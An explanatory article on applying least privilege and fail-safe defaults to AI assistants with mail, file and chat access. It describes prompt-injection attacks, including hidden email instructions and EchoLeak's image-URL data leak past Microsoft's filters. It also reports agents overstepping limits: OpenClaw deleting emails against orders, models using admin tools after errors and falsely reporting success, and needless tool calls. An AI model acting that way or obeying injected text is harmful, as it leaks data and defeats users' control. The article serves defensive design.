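# Least privilege and fail-safe defaults for AI assistants that can read company data and send messages

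## What do the two principles say, and what does an assistant's authority consist of?

An AI assistant, as companies now use the term, is a language model (a program trained to continue and answer text) that other software runs in a loop, so that it can search a mailbox, open a file or send a message and then act on the results. Engineers call such a system an agent, and we use the two words interchangeably here. Each operation that an agent can request is called a tool. An agent with access to email, chat and shared files can do a good deal of office work, but it can also send a confidential document to a stranger or write to a customer who should not have been contacted, either because an outsider tricked the model or because the model made a mistake on its own.

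Two computer security principles from 1975 apply directly to AI assistants. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the authority its task needs. A fail-safe default means that the system refuses access unless something expressly permits it. Both limit the harm a program can do when it behaves badly, without making it behave any better. They are useful for AI assistants mainly because nobody can fully predict how an assistant will behave.

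The example is a 200-person company with a shared sales mailbox that both customers and strangers can write to. Its assistant reads the mailbox, searches the company's files and drafts replies, which the sales staff check and send themselves. The files include price lists and old quotes, as well as contracts, personnel records and one or two folders that nobody remembers sharing. Nobody at the company has yet asked whether the assistant could send a reply on its own.

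### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Both principles are among the eight that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. They based the list on experience, because no one had a method for building a large system without flaws, and they described the principles as warnings more than absolute rules.

On least privilege, they wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main concern was accidents and errors, rather than attackers, because a program with few privileges does less damage when something goes wrong. They added that if someone misuses a privilege, only the programs that hold it need an audit. If one of the example company's confidential quotes turned up at a competitor, an investigator would have far less to audit if two of the company's programs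 could send mail to outsiders than if forty could.

The rule for fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credited to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". The system denies access by default, and its protection mechanism identifies the conditions under which access is allowed. The opposite design allows access by default and lists what to forbid. Saltzer and Schroeder objected that in any large system people will have thought too little about some objects, so the default alone will determine access to them.

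Their other argument is that an error in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access that no one notices. Suppose the company's administrator lists the folders that the assistant may read and forgets the price list. The next draft has no prices, someone in sales complains, and she adds the folder that afternoon. If she instead lists forbidden folders and forgets the personnel records, the drafts look fine, and the omission can go unnoticed for years until somebody asks the assistant about salaries. The argument assumes that somebody sees the refusal. A person who cannot open a file will say so, but an overnight job that fails may only add a line to a log.

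Both principles depend on another from the same list, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of software that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then.

A company can satisfy either least privilege or fail-safe defaults while breaking the other. Least privilege governs the size of a grant, meaning a setting that gives a program authority it would otherwise lack. The default governs what happens where no one has made a grant or even considered one. The example company's administrator might limit its assistant to three tools, which read the sales mailbox, search files and create drafts. Some months later, the supplier of the mail software could add a fourth tool, "send", that is switched on when it arrives. The administrator's original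 choice would have been sound, but the assistant could now send messages without her having decided to allow it. In the reverse case, a system refuses everything until an administrator approves it, which satisfies fail-safe defaults, but the administrator breaks least privilege by approving everything.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools are in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, and a growing share of them perform actions.

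Writers on agent security have nonetheless taken up least privilege far more readily than fail-safe defaults. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds its design on four principles, which include least privilege and complete mediation but not fail-safe defaults. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) makes least privilege one of its three fundamental principles and mentions fail-safe defaults only in a parenthesis. Often the idea of fail-safe defaults is included under least privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, defines least privilege to include a requirement that any widening of an agent's access be explicitly authorised, which amounts to a fail-safe default. When the two principles are combined, though, a company that understands least privilege as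 trimming its agents' current permissions may never ask what permissions future tools and agents will start with.

### The path of one request

Following a request from start to finish shows what authority there is to trim. A salesperson asks the assistant to draft a reply to the customer who wanted renewal prices. The surrounding software, an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop, passes her message to the model along with a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, its description and the arguments it accepts.

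The model then produces text, which is its only output. To search the mailbox, it writes a structured request that names the search tool and supplies the search terms. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The surrounding software reads the request, carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns an ordinary answer. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes the same cycle in five steps.

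For anything involving mail, the surrounding software uses a connector, which links the agent to a service such as Gmail or Slack. The connector stores a credential, typically a token that carries a set of named permissions (OAuth scopes). It presents this token to the mail server, which checks it and carries out the request. The salesperson's one sentence probably triggers four such requests: to search the mailbox, read the customer's message, search the files for prices, and create the draft. A request to send the reply would differ only in the name of the tool.

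| Step | Authority present | How a refusal can happen |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The salesperson's own rights to read files and write to people | The software turns away people who may not use the assistant |
| Model | None | The model may decline, with no guarantee that it will next time |
| Proposed tool call | None: it is text that names a tool and its arguments | The proposal has no effect until the software acts on it |
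| Surrounding software | The choice of which proposals to run | The software rejects a tool, a file or a recipient |
| Connector | The operations that its developers built into it | The connector has no "send" operation |
| Stored credential | The permissions that someone approved when connecting the account | The credential lacks permission to send, so the server rejects the call |
| Mail server | The power to deliver | The server applies the company's own mail rules |

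The model appears to decide what the assistant does, but it holds no authority itself. Through a given connector, the assistant can take only the actions that the credential permits (P), the connector offers (O), and the surrounding software is willing to run (R). Its authority there is the overlap of these sets, P ∩ O ∩ R, and its total authority is all of these overlaps combined across its connectors. Good behaviour by the model makes some of these actions less likely but does not remove them from the set. The formula also depends on complete mediation, meaning that every action must pass through the connector and the surrounding software. If the assistant has a tool for running code on a machine where the credential is stored in a readable file, it can bypass both, and only P limits what it can do with that credential.

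The combined permissions of all connectors matter most for send capability, which is the ability to make a message or data reach anyone other than the user the agent is working for. Removing the "send mail" permission achieves little if the chat connector can post in a channel that includes customers. Sharing a file with an outside address and sending a calendar invitation also count. Fetching a web page can count too, because the agent can write company data into the address it requests.

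The sample code in OpenAI's guide includes a small example of a fail-safe default. A short routine receives the name of a tool from the model, runs the matching function if the name is "get_weather" or "send_email", and raises an error for any other name. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict and forbid every other request the model might make. The sample follows least privilege less closely, because the model supplies both the recipient and the body of the email, although the function only prints them. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI recommends that developers not ask the model for values their software already knows, and gives the example of a refund tool that takes the order number from the program. This advice is about reliability, but it also narrows the assistant's authority. For example, a reply tool that takes its recipient from the customer's original message cannot write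 to anyone else.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, a 2026 paper, treats the set of tools visible to the model as the agent's standing authority and proposes exposing risky tools only when a task calls for them. Hiding a tool makes the model less likely to request it, but the assistant still has the authority to send mail if the software would run "send mail" when a request names it.

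This is why much of the recent security literature looks for an enforcement point (formerly called a reference monitor), which is software outside the model that every action must pass through and that can refuse it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues for treating the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. The check is then the same whether a forbidden action stems from an attack, an error or a model pursuing its own aims, which fits well with Saltzer and Schroeder's concern with accidents. The paper also acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what people wanted.

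### A deputy with two masters

Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's action may involve four different parties: whoever asked for the task, whatever chose the action, whatever holds the credential, and the service that receives the request. At the example company, these are the salesperson, the model, the connector and the mail server.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described it in 1988 with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The directory also contained the company's billing records, and a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked only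 that the compiler was allowed to write there, so the output replaced the bills.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became dangerous only when someone gave the compiler an extra licence. Similarly, a harmless assistant can become dangerous when it gains another connector. Hardy, who had lost the data, also considered having the compiler check for forbidden file names, but saw that somebody would have to revise the check whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The same objection to exclusion lists applies to agents.

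*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines the problem for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when an action reaches a resource such that (user, resource) is not in R but (agent, resource) is. In the paper's example, which involves no outsider, an employee without access to the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, provides it. The natural fix is to have the agent act with the employee's permissions instead of its own wider ones.

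That cure does less against prompt injection, which is text in an email, page or file that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. Suppose a stranger emails the example company's sales mailbox and includes a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to look up last year's contract prices and put them in its reply. A salesperson later asks the assistant for a draft. She is entitled to read those contracts and to write to outsiders, so the pair (user, resource) is in R, and a check of her permissions does not stop the stranger from using her authority through the model.

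The check does not cover where the instruction came from. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two separate graphs, one recording who passed authority to whom and the other recording where each piece of content originated. A mailbox belongs in both, because the assistant needs permission to read it and anyone with the address can send text to the model through it.

Hardy could fix his compiler by giving it a separate token for each file. Each token identified the file and carried permission to write to it, so the user's authority and the compiler's own never mixed. Language models have no such separation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the technology "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported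 the NCSC's view that the traditional remedies for confused deputies do not apply to language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to consider whether a language model is the right tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Least privilege reduces the impact. If the assistant can only create drafts, the stranger's email produces a draft with contract prices in it. The salesperson may notice the prices, or she may miss them and press send. If the assistant could send messages itself, she would have no chance to catch the mistake before the email went out.

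### Why an agent's needs are hard to list in advance

Least privilege assumes that someone can say what the job requires. This is feasible for a conventional program such as a phone app, an example used in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025). The app does a fixed set of things, its developer picks the matching permissions from a menu, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such fixed purpose. The paper describes a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy would let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and touch nothing else. That policy is easy to write once the user has made the request, but nobody could have written it beforehand. If the user then asks for a summary of the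 issue, the policy has to change again, after the agent has already read text that outsiders may have written. Clearing the agent's memory before setting a new policy would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned about the task.

The administrator at the example company faces the same difficulty. A reply about renewal prices needs the price list, a question about what the company promised a customer last year needs the contracts, and a question about who is behind on payments needs the accounts. A permanent grant that never blocks a task has to cover everything that any task might need, while each task uses only a small part of it. The rest is excess authority, available to any instruction that gets into the model's input. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixed, hand-written access policies soon become inadequate for agents, and the Singapore Consensus calls for permissions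 that follow the current task.

This seems right for a general assistant that takes requests from people all day, but less so for much of what companies run. An automation is any agent, scheduled routine or background job that acts without a person starting each action, and many automations have a purpose as settled as a phone app's. A routine that summarises the sales mailbox every night needs permission only to read that mailbox and deliver the summary to one place. The possibility that it will need more is a poor reason to grant it more.

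Even for the general assistant, the administrator can be fairly sure that drafting a reply will never require sending it, because at this company sending is the salesperson's job. She cannot predict which files next week's questions will require. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines confinement as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release what it reads. An assistant that can read widely but cannot send messages falls short of confinement, since an employee may still coax it into revealing a salary. But the company can decide whether the assistant may send messages before it knows what anyone will ask, and without first deciding which files the assistant may read.

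## Is it enough to tell the assistant not to send?

The easiest way to make that decision is to write it into the model's instructions. Suppose the example company's administrator gives the assistant a credential that permits sending, leaves "send mail" in its list of tools, and adds one sentence to its instructions telling it never to send a message until a salesperson has approved it. This takes her a minute and requires no new software. It would probably work most of the time, since developers train their models to follow instructions.

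The instruction not to send is still only text, though, and the model receives it together with the salesperson's requests and whatever customers and strangers have written. The instruction can drop out of what the model receives. The model can also take a step that nobody asked for and that the instruction does not clearly cover, or it can follow an instruction in an email instead.

### A rule that dropped out of the conversation

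In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails in her inbox it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent, an open-source assistant called OpenClaw running on her Mac mini, started deleting emails anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his weblog. Her screenshots show the agent preparing to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. She wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill the program. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later message from the agent acknowledging that it had trashed and archived "hundreds of emails".

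Yue blamed the size of her inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches that limit, the surrounding software uses a model to summarise everything so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Her email routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox that never filled the window. Her real inbox did, and by her account the summary left out the instruction to wait.

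The evidence for all this is Yue's own posts and screenshots, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) uses the word "reportedly" in its entry. Yue was not certain of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. The agent's apology does not show the cause either. When she asked whether it remembered her rule, it answered that it did and had violated it, but her question had restated the rule, so the model could have given that answer even if the summary had dropped it.

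An experiment makes her explanation more credible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox and tools to list, read and delete emails, and instructed it not to act until told to. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), the software compacted it and a scripted user wrote something like "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

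The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails without approval in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was gone. When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, unapproved deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. Losing the rule therefore explains many of the deletions, but the agent sometimes deleted emails even when the rule was still in its context. The experiment used only one model, the freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b, and stronger models may do better.

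Estimates of how often rules disappear vary widely. In a larger test, Wang and colleagues planted rules in long transcripts and found that 17% survived on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent, and found that the summaries preserved about 81% of what users had specified. Part of the difference is probably because Wang's team used mostly smaller models and built many of its transcripts by joining separate conversations.

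The 81% is less reassuring than it looks, because the losses were uneven. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what the agent should build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what it should leave alone, and "do not send" is an instruction of that second kind. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task, and the task can continue without a prohibition. A lost requirement can often be recovered from the half-finished work, but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation. In Salle and colleagues' own tests, the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, and the models still left some out. Of three rules against cheating, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73, those by GPT-5.4 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 0.51.

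Whether a rule survives compaction depends largely on where it is stored. In the setup Salle's team used, the software puts the summary into a fresh context together with the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The administrator's sentence would survive if she had put it in the system prompt. If a salesperson tells the assistant in the middle of a long session not to contact a certain customer until the lawyers have answered, that instruction has no such protection. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the contents of OpenClaw's memory file also survive compaction, but Yue's agent wrote her rule into that file only after the deletions.

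Wang's team also tested a fix in which a second, small model reads only the user's messages and copies any standing rule into a register, which the software attaches to every summary. The register retained over 90% of the rules. In multiple-choice questions about what to do next, the share of answers that respected the rule rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. This is a large improvement for very little computing time, and a company that relies on instructions given in conversation should want something like it. However, the register only makes sure that the model sees the rule, and everything else the model sees can still influence what it does.

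Yue's orders to stop were also instructions. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". None of the messages in her screenshots consisted of that word alone, so presumably each went to the model as more text. A command that the surrounding software recognises and carries out itself would not have depended on the model.

### Doing more than the request requires

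Yue's agent did something she had forbidden, but agents also exceed requests when nobody has forbidden anything and no attacker is involved. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much private data agents look up beyond what a request calls for. It tested seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families on 720 requests in eight domains, including banking, healthcare, and email and calendars, with six tools available for each request. Annotators determined the smallest set of tools that the user's literal words required, and every call outside that set counted as excess.

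All seven models called more tools than they needed, averaging 1.72 for each tool needed and ranging from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Wording had the largest effect. Each request had precise, moderate and vague versions, and the ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and 2.7 for vague ones. Email and calendars had the lowest average ratio of the eight domains, 1.27.

The annotators applied a strict standard. When a user asked for "an update on my finances", they allowed the assistant to look up only the checking account balance, so the savings balance, transactions, cards and account holder's details all counted as excess. Plenty of people would have wanted the savings balance, so the researchers asked human judges about 340 of the excess calls. The judges called 71.2% of them unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. Even for vague requests, they called 63.9% unwanted.

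The study then added various instructions to the prompt. The table gives averages over all seven models. The number of unneeded calls per needed tool is the total calls per needed tool minus the share of needed tools that the agent called.

| Instruction added | Calls per tool needed | Share of needed tools called | Unneeded calls per tool needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Restate the request before acting | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
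| Do only what the user explicitly asked | 1.42 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Access the minimum data and follow least privilege | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

A two-sentence instruction to follow the principle of least privilege removed about 60% of the models' unneeded tool calls, but it also made them miss more of the tools they did need. Their low score for asking questions is partly an artefact of the test, because nobody answered them. A list of exactly the tools each request needed worked almost perfectly, but the researchers could write it only because they already knew the right answer for every request. When they added spare tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. An administrator, who does not know what tomorrow's requests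 will need, would have to include many spare tools.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues also had models check their own plans. The model lists the tools it intends to call, cites the words in the request that justify each one, and removes any it cannot justify. Across four models, this lowered the ratio on the vaguer requests from 2.28 to 1.68. Asking only for the justifications raised it to 2.42. The models could find a reason for nearly any tool, and a vague request gave them plenty of words to cite.

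All of this concerns looking things up. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the question of sending. It tested whether agents use a powerful tool when an ordinary one would do. Each of its 544 simulated tasks came with six tools, any of which could finish the job. Three had ordinary permissions and three had broader ones, such as an administrator's override. The ordinary tools failed on the first call with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and worked on the next. The researchers recorded a violation if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

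Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed under 10%. Errors led even the models with low rates to choose powerful tools more often. GPT-5.2 chose one straight away in only 5 tasks, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. In one of the paper's examples, a small model asked to enrol a student used the normal enrolment tool and received a message that the service was briefly unavailable and that it should retry. Instead, it switched to an administrative tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, and reported success.

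At the example company, the equivalent would be an assistant that uses "send mail" after its "create draft" call times out, because the customer is waiting for an answer. The administrator's sentence forbids this. Yang's study also tested an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and to retry before escalating. The instruction reduced violations, but less so after errors, when violations were most likely.

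Further training worked better. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on examples of careful tool choice, then by trial and error with a penalty for escalating too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests. Ordinary safety training did not have this effect. One method taught Qwen2.5-7B to refuse most harmful requests, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests is evidently a different skill from choosing the less privileged of two permitted tools, so a company cannot infer the second from a developer's claims about the first.

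The test was hard because the powerful tools never failed and the ordinary ones always did at first. The agents were also free to use any tool, so in the basic test they broke no explicit rule. Even so, the results are a good reason not to give a "send" tool to an assistant that will never need it. Without the tool, the assistant can't resort to it, however many errors it meets.

### When a stranger supplies the instruction

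A stranger might email the sales mailbox and claim that a salesperson has already approved the reply. The administrator's instruction is to wait for approval, but it gives the model no reliable way to check whether an approval is genuine.

In June 2025 Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent. If the agent has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing. If it reads nothing an outsider could have written, the outsider cannot give it orders. If it cannot communicate with the outside, it may follow the orders and assemble the data, but the data stays inside the company. Each capability is fairly harmless alone, and a company tends to add them one at a time, connecting first the files, then the mailbox,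 and then a tool that sends messages.

In October 2025, Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta's wording is broader than Willison's because "change things" includes deleting an inbox.

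The example company's assistant has to read customers' mail and consult the company's files, so the fairly clear choice is to give up its ability to send. However, an assistant with only two of the properties is not always safe. One that reads strangers' mail and can send messages, but has no access to the files, cannot leak a contract, but a stranger could still make it write something absurd or abusive to customers in the company's name. The rule also doesn't help against the model's own mistakes, which can happen without untrusted input.

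A flaw found in 2025 shows how hard it can be to spot a way for data to leave a company. Researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered the flaw, which they called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's email and documents. In the attack, an outsider sends an employee an email with instructions worded as if for a human reader. The employee does not have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions. Its answer contains an image whose web address includes confidential data, and loading the image sends that data to the attacker.

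In this attack, data leaked when Copilot displayed an answer, without Copilot sending any email, so an instruction never to send mail without approval would not clearly have applied. Microsoft already had a filter meant to catch injected instructions and restrictions on outside links and images, but the researchers found a way around each of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers. The fix closed the route the researchers had found, but the model still did not inherently separate instructions from data.

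### How often models follow injected instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest of several measurements of this risk from that year, a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it well enough to meet set criteria. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. The attackers could see the agent's full conversation, which a stranger writing to a sales mailbox could not.

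*LivePI* (2026) is closer to the example company's situation because it tested injections that arrive by email and try, for example, to make the assistant forward a summary of private messages to an outsider. These succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Injections through a group chat worked against every model tested, which the paper attributes at least partly to the way the agent handled chat content. A company that has reviewed the risks from its mailbox should therefore review its chat connector as well.

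Other tests found higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reported success rates of 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 66.2% against GPT-5.2 in tests built around legal work. One of its most effective attacks replaced the recipient of a confidential email with somebody else, and succeeded in up to 88.2% of cases.

These rates depend as much on the tests as on the models. GPT-5.4 followed 12.6% of the injections in *INFUSE* and 58.1% of those in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that a test by the security company Gray Swan could mislead when used to compare Claude with another developer's model, because its automated attacker had learned its methods against Claude models. The administrator can't predict from any single rate how her assistant would do against the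 strangers who actually write to her.

Even the lowest success rates would be worrying for a mailbox that anyone can write to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, the chance that at least one of 200 emails succeeds is about 63%. At 2%, the lowest rate for email in *LivePI*, 50 emails give about the same chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one email will probably resist a near copy, but a persistent attacker will keep changing the wording until something works.

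Newer models may have lower rates, but this can't be assumed for any particular model. *INFUSE* found that newer or more capable models were not consistently more robust. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 did better than the older GPT-5, which followed 26.3% of the injections, but the small GPT-5-Nano did better than both, following 8.4%. A low rate also doesn't always mean that a model resists injections. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* attributes OSS-120B's fairly low rate to its limited context, which made it miss the injected text. In the competition, a model's family and how its developer trained it mattered more than its capability.

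### What the sentence is worth

The administrator's sentence is still worth writing, because permissions are crude. A mail server can check whether a credential allows sending, but it cannot distinguish a routine renewal quote from a reply to a customer who has just threatened to sue. The administrator can tell the assistant to flag complaints, keep one customer's prices out of another's quote and ask when a request is unclear. The model will apply these instructions to situations she never imagined, which a list of permitted tools cannot do. Most of an assistant's usefulness, tact and ordinary good behaviour comes from instructions and training.

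The experiments also support this. The inbox agent obeyed its rule in all 100 sessions until compaction, and a short reminder about least privilege removed more than half of the unneeded calls in *OVERACT*. The better summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also a sign of progress. But DeepSeek's newer model overreached far more than its older one, although the older one also missed more of the tools it needed. Still, developers have strong commercial reasons to want obedient agents, so some further progress seems likely.

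Making an assistant more obedient cannot guarantee that it won't send a message, because it still has the authority to send. Testing cannot guarantee this either. If an assistant breaks a rule in none of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Yue had weeks of successful trials on her small inbox, but the condition that led the assistant to break her rule never arose in them.

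Whether a low failure rate is good enough depends on how much harm one failure does. If an assistant occasionally posts an internal summary before anyone has looked at it, a written instruction is probably all the company needs. But nobody can take back a contract sent to a stranger, and an attacker will look for the one case in a thousand where the instruction fails. Here the administrator should give the assistant a credential without the "send mail" permission. She should keep the written instruction too, but reword it to say that the assistant prepares drafts and a salesperson sends them. Otherwise the assistant may tell a colleague that a reply has gone out when it is still in the drafts folder.

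## Can reading, drafting and sending be permitted separately?

Whether the administrator can get such a credential depends on the service that issues it. Microsoft has a permission that allows drafting but not sending. Google has no such permission for Gmail, so a company that wants drafts saved in a Gmail mailbox must block sending in its own software.

Unless reading, drafting and sending have separate permissions, a user who loses trust in an assistant may have to withdraw all of its access. Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct, a personal AI assistant, had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The email was innocuous, but she disconnected Instinct from her email, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. A read-only credential would have prevented the message while still letting Instinct search her mail.

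The service itself enforces the credential's OAuth scopes. Nylas, which sells email connections to software developers, says a read-only token can't be used to send email even if the developer's code tries to. The service therefore blocks sending even when the model, the connector and the company's own software have all gone wrong.

### What Gmail, Microsoft and Slack allow

Google lists one scope for reading Gmail (gmail.readonly) and another for sending (gmail.send), and neither includes the other. The scope for drafts, gmail.compose, also allows sending; Google describes it as "Manage drafts and send emails". The broader gmail.modify covers reading, composing and sending. Google also has narrower scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside the Gmail window. These scopes apply only while the user is using the add-on, but a single one still covers both drafts and sending. The gmail.insert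 scope lets an app add emails to the user's own mailbox without sending them, but it doesn't cover drafts.

The gmail.compose and gmail.modify scopes both allow sending, but other companies' descriptions can omit this. Knit's *Gmail Scopes* describes gmail.compose as "Create and open email drafts", and Scalekit's *Gmail Scopes* summarises gmail.modify as "Read and modify (but not delete)". An administrator who relied on these descriptions could approve a credential that can send mail while believing she had ruled that out.

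Microsoft separates these permissions better. Programs reach the mail, calendars and files in Microsoft 365 through an interface called Microsoft Graph. Its Mail.Read permission covers reading, Mail.ReadWrite adds creating, changing and deleting mail, and Mail.Send covers sending. A company can therefore let an assistant write drafts but not send them by granting Mail.ReadWrite without Mail.Send. The description of a related permission, *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, makes the division explicit: "Does not include permission to send mail." But because Mail.ReadWrite also covers deleting, the assistant could still empty the mailbox, much as Summer Yue's agent set out to do.

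On Slack, the permission to post is chat:write, which Scalekit lists separately from permission to read channels. Its name doesn't show who will see a post, which is everyone in the channel. Anthropic's *What the Claude Slack app can access* says that the Claude app reads and posts only in channels where a workspace member has added it, and in direct messages with users who have linked their accounts. It never works in channels shared with another company, whatever the settings. But it can find material from other public channels through search, and it may reply to messages that do not mention it if the model determines that they warrant a reply. The limits depend on how the supplier has built its app, so another supplier's app could hold the same posting permission without any of them.

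| Permission | Read | Draft | Send | What else to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | Also shows the mailbox settings |
| Gmail: gmail.compose | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | No narrower scope for drafts exists |
| Gmail: gmail.send | No | No | Yes | Any recipient |
| Gmail: gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can move mail to the bin, but not delete it permanently |
| Microsoft: Mail.Read | Yes | No | No | One mailbox or all of them, depending on the type of grant |
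| Microsoft: Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | Yes | No | Can delete mail |
| Microsoft: Mail.Send | No | No | Yes | One sender or any employee, depending on the type of grant |
| Slack: chat:write | No | No | Yes | The channel's membership determines the audience |

None of these permissions limits what a message may contain or who may receive it. The mail permissions also don't distinguish a customer's question from a confidential thread in the same mailbox. The company needs its own software to enforce limits like these.

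### One mailbox or every mailbox

The same Microsoft permission can cover very different amounts of mail. An app with delegated permissions acts on behalf of a signed-in user, while one with application permissions acts, in Microsoft's words, "without a signed-in user". According to Quest's *Azure Active Directory Graph*, Mail.Read as an application permission covers all mailboxes, and Mail.Send lets the app "Send mail as any user". With such permissions, an assistant for the example company's sales team could read the personnel manager's email and write to customers as the chief executive.

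Microsoft says that wider permissions usually carry a suffix such as "All", and that a permission without one covers, by default, only data the signed-in user owns. Mail.Send has no suffix in either form, so an administrator cannot tell the two forms apart by name and has to check the type of grant as well.

If an automation needs an application permission, she can limit it to named mailboxes by giving the app a role in Exchange, the mail system behind Microsoft 365. She must also remove any company-wide grant of the same permission, because Exchange applies both grants and the app could otherwise still use the permission on every mailbox.

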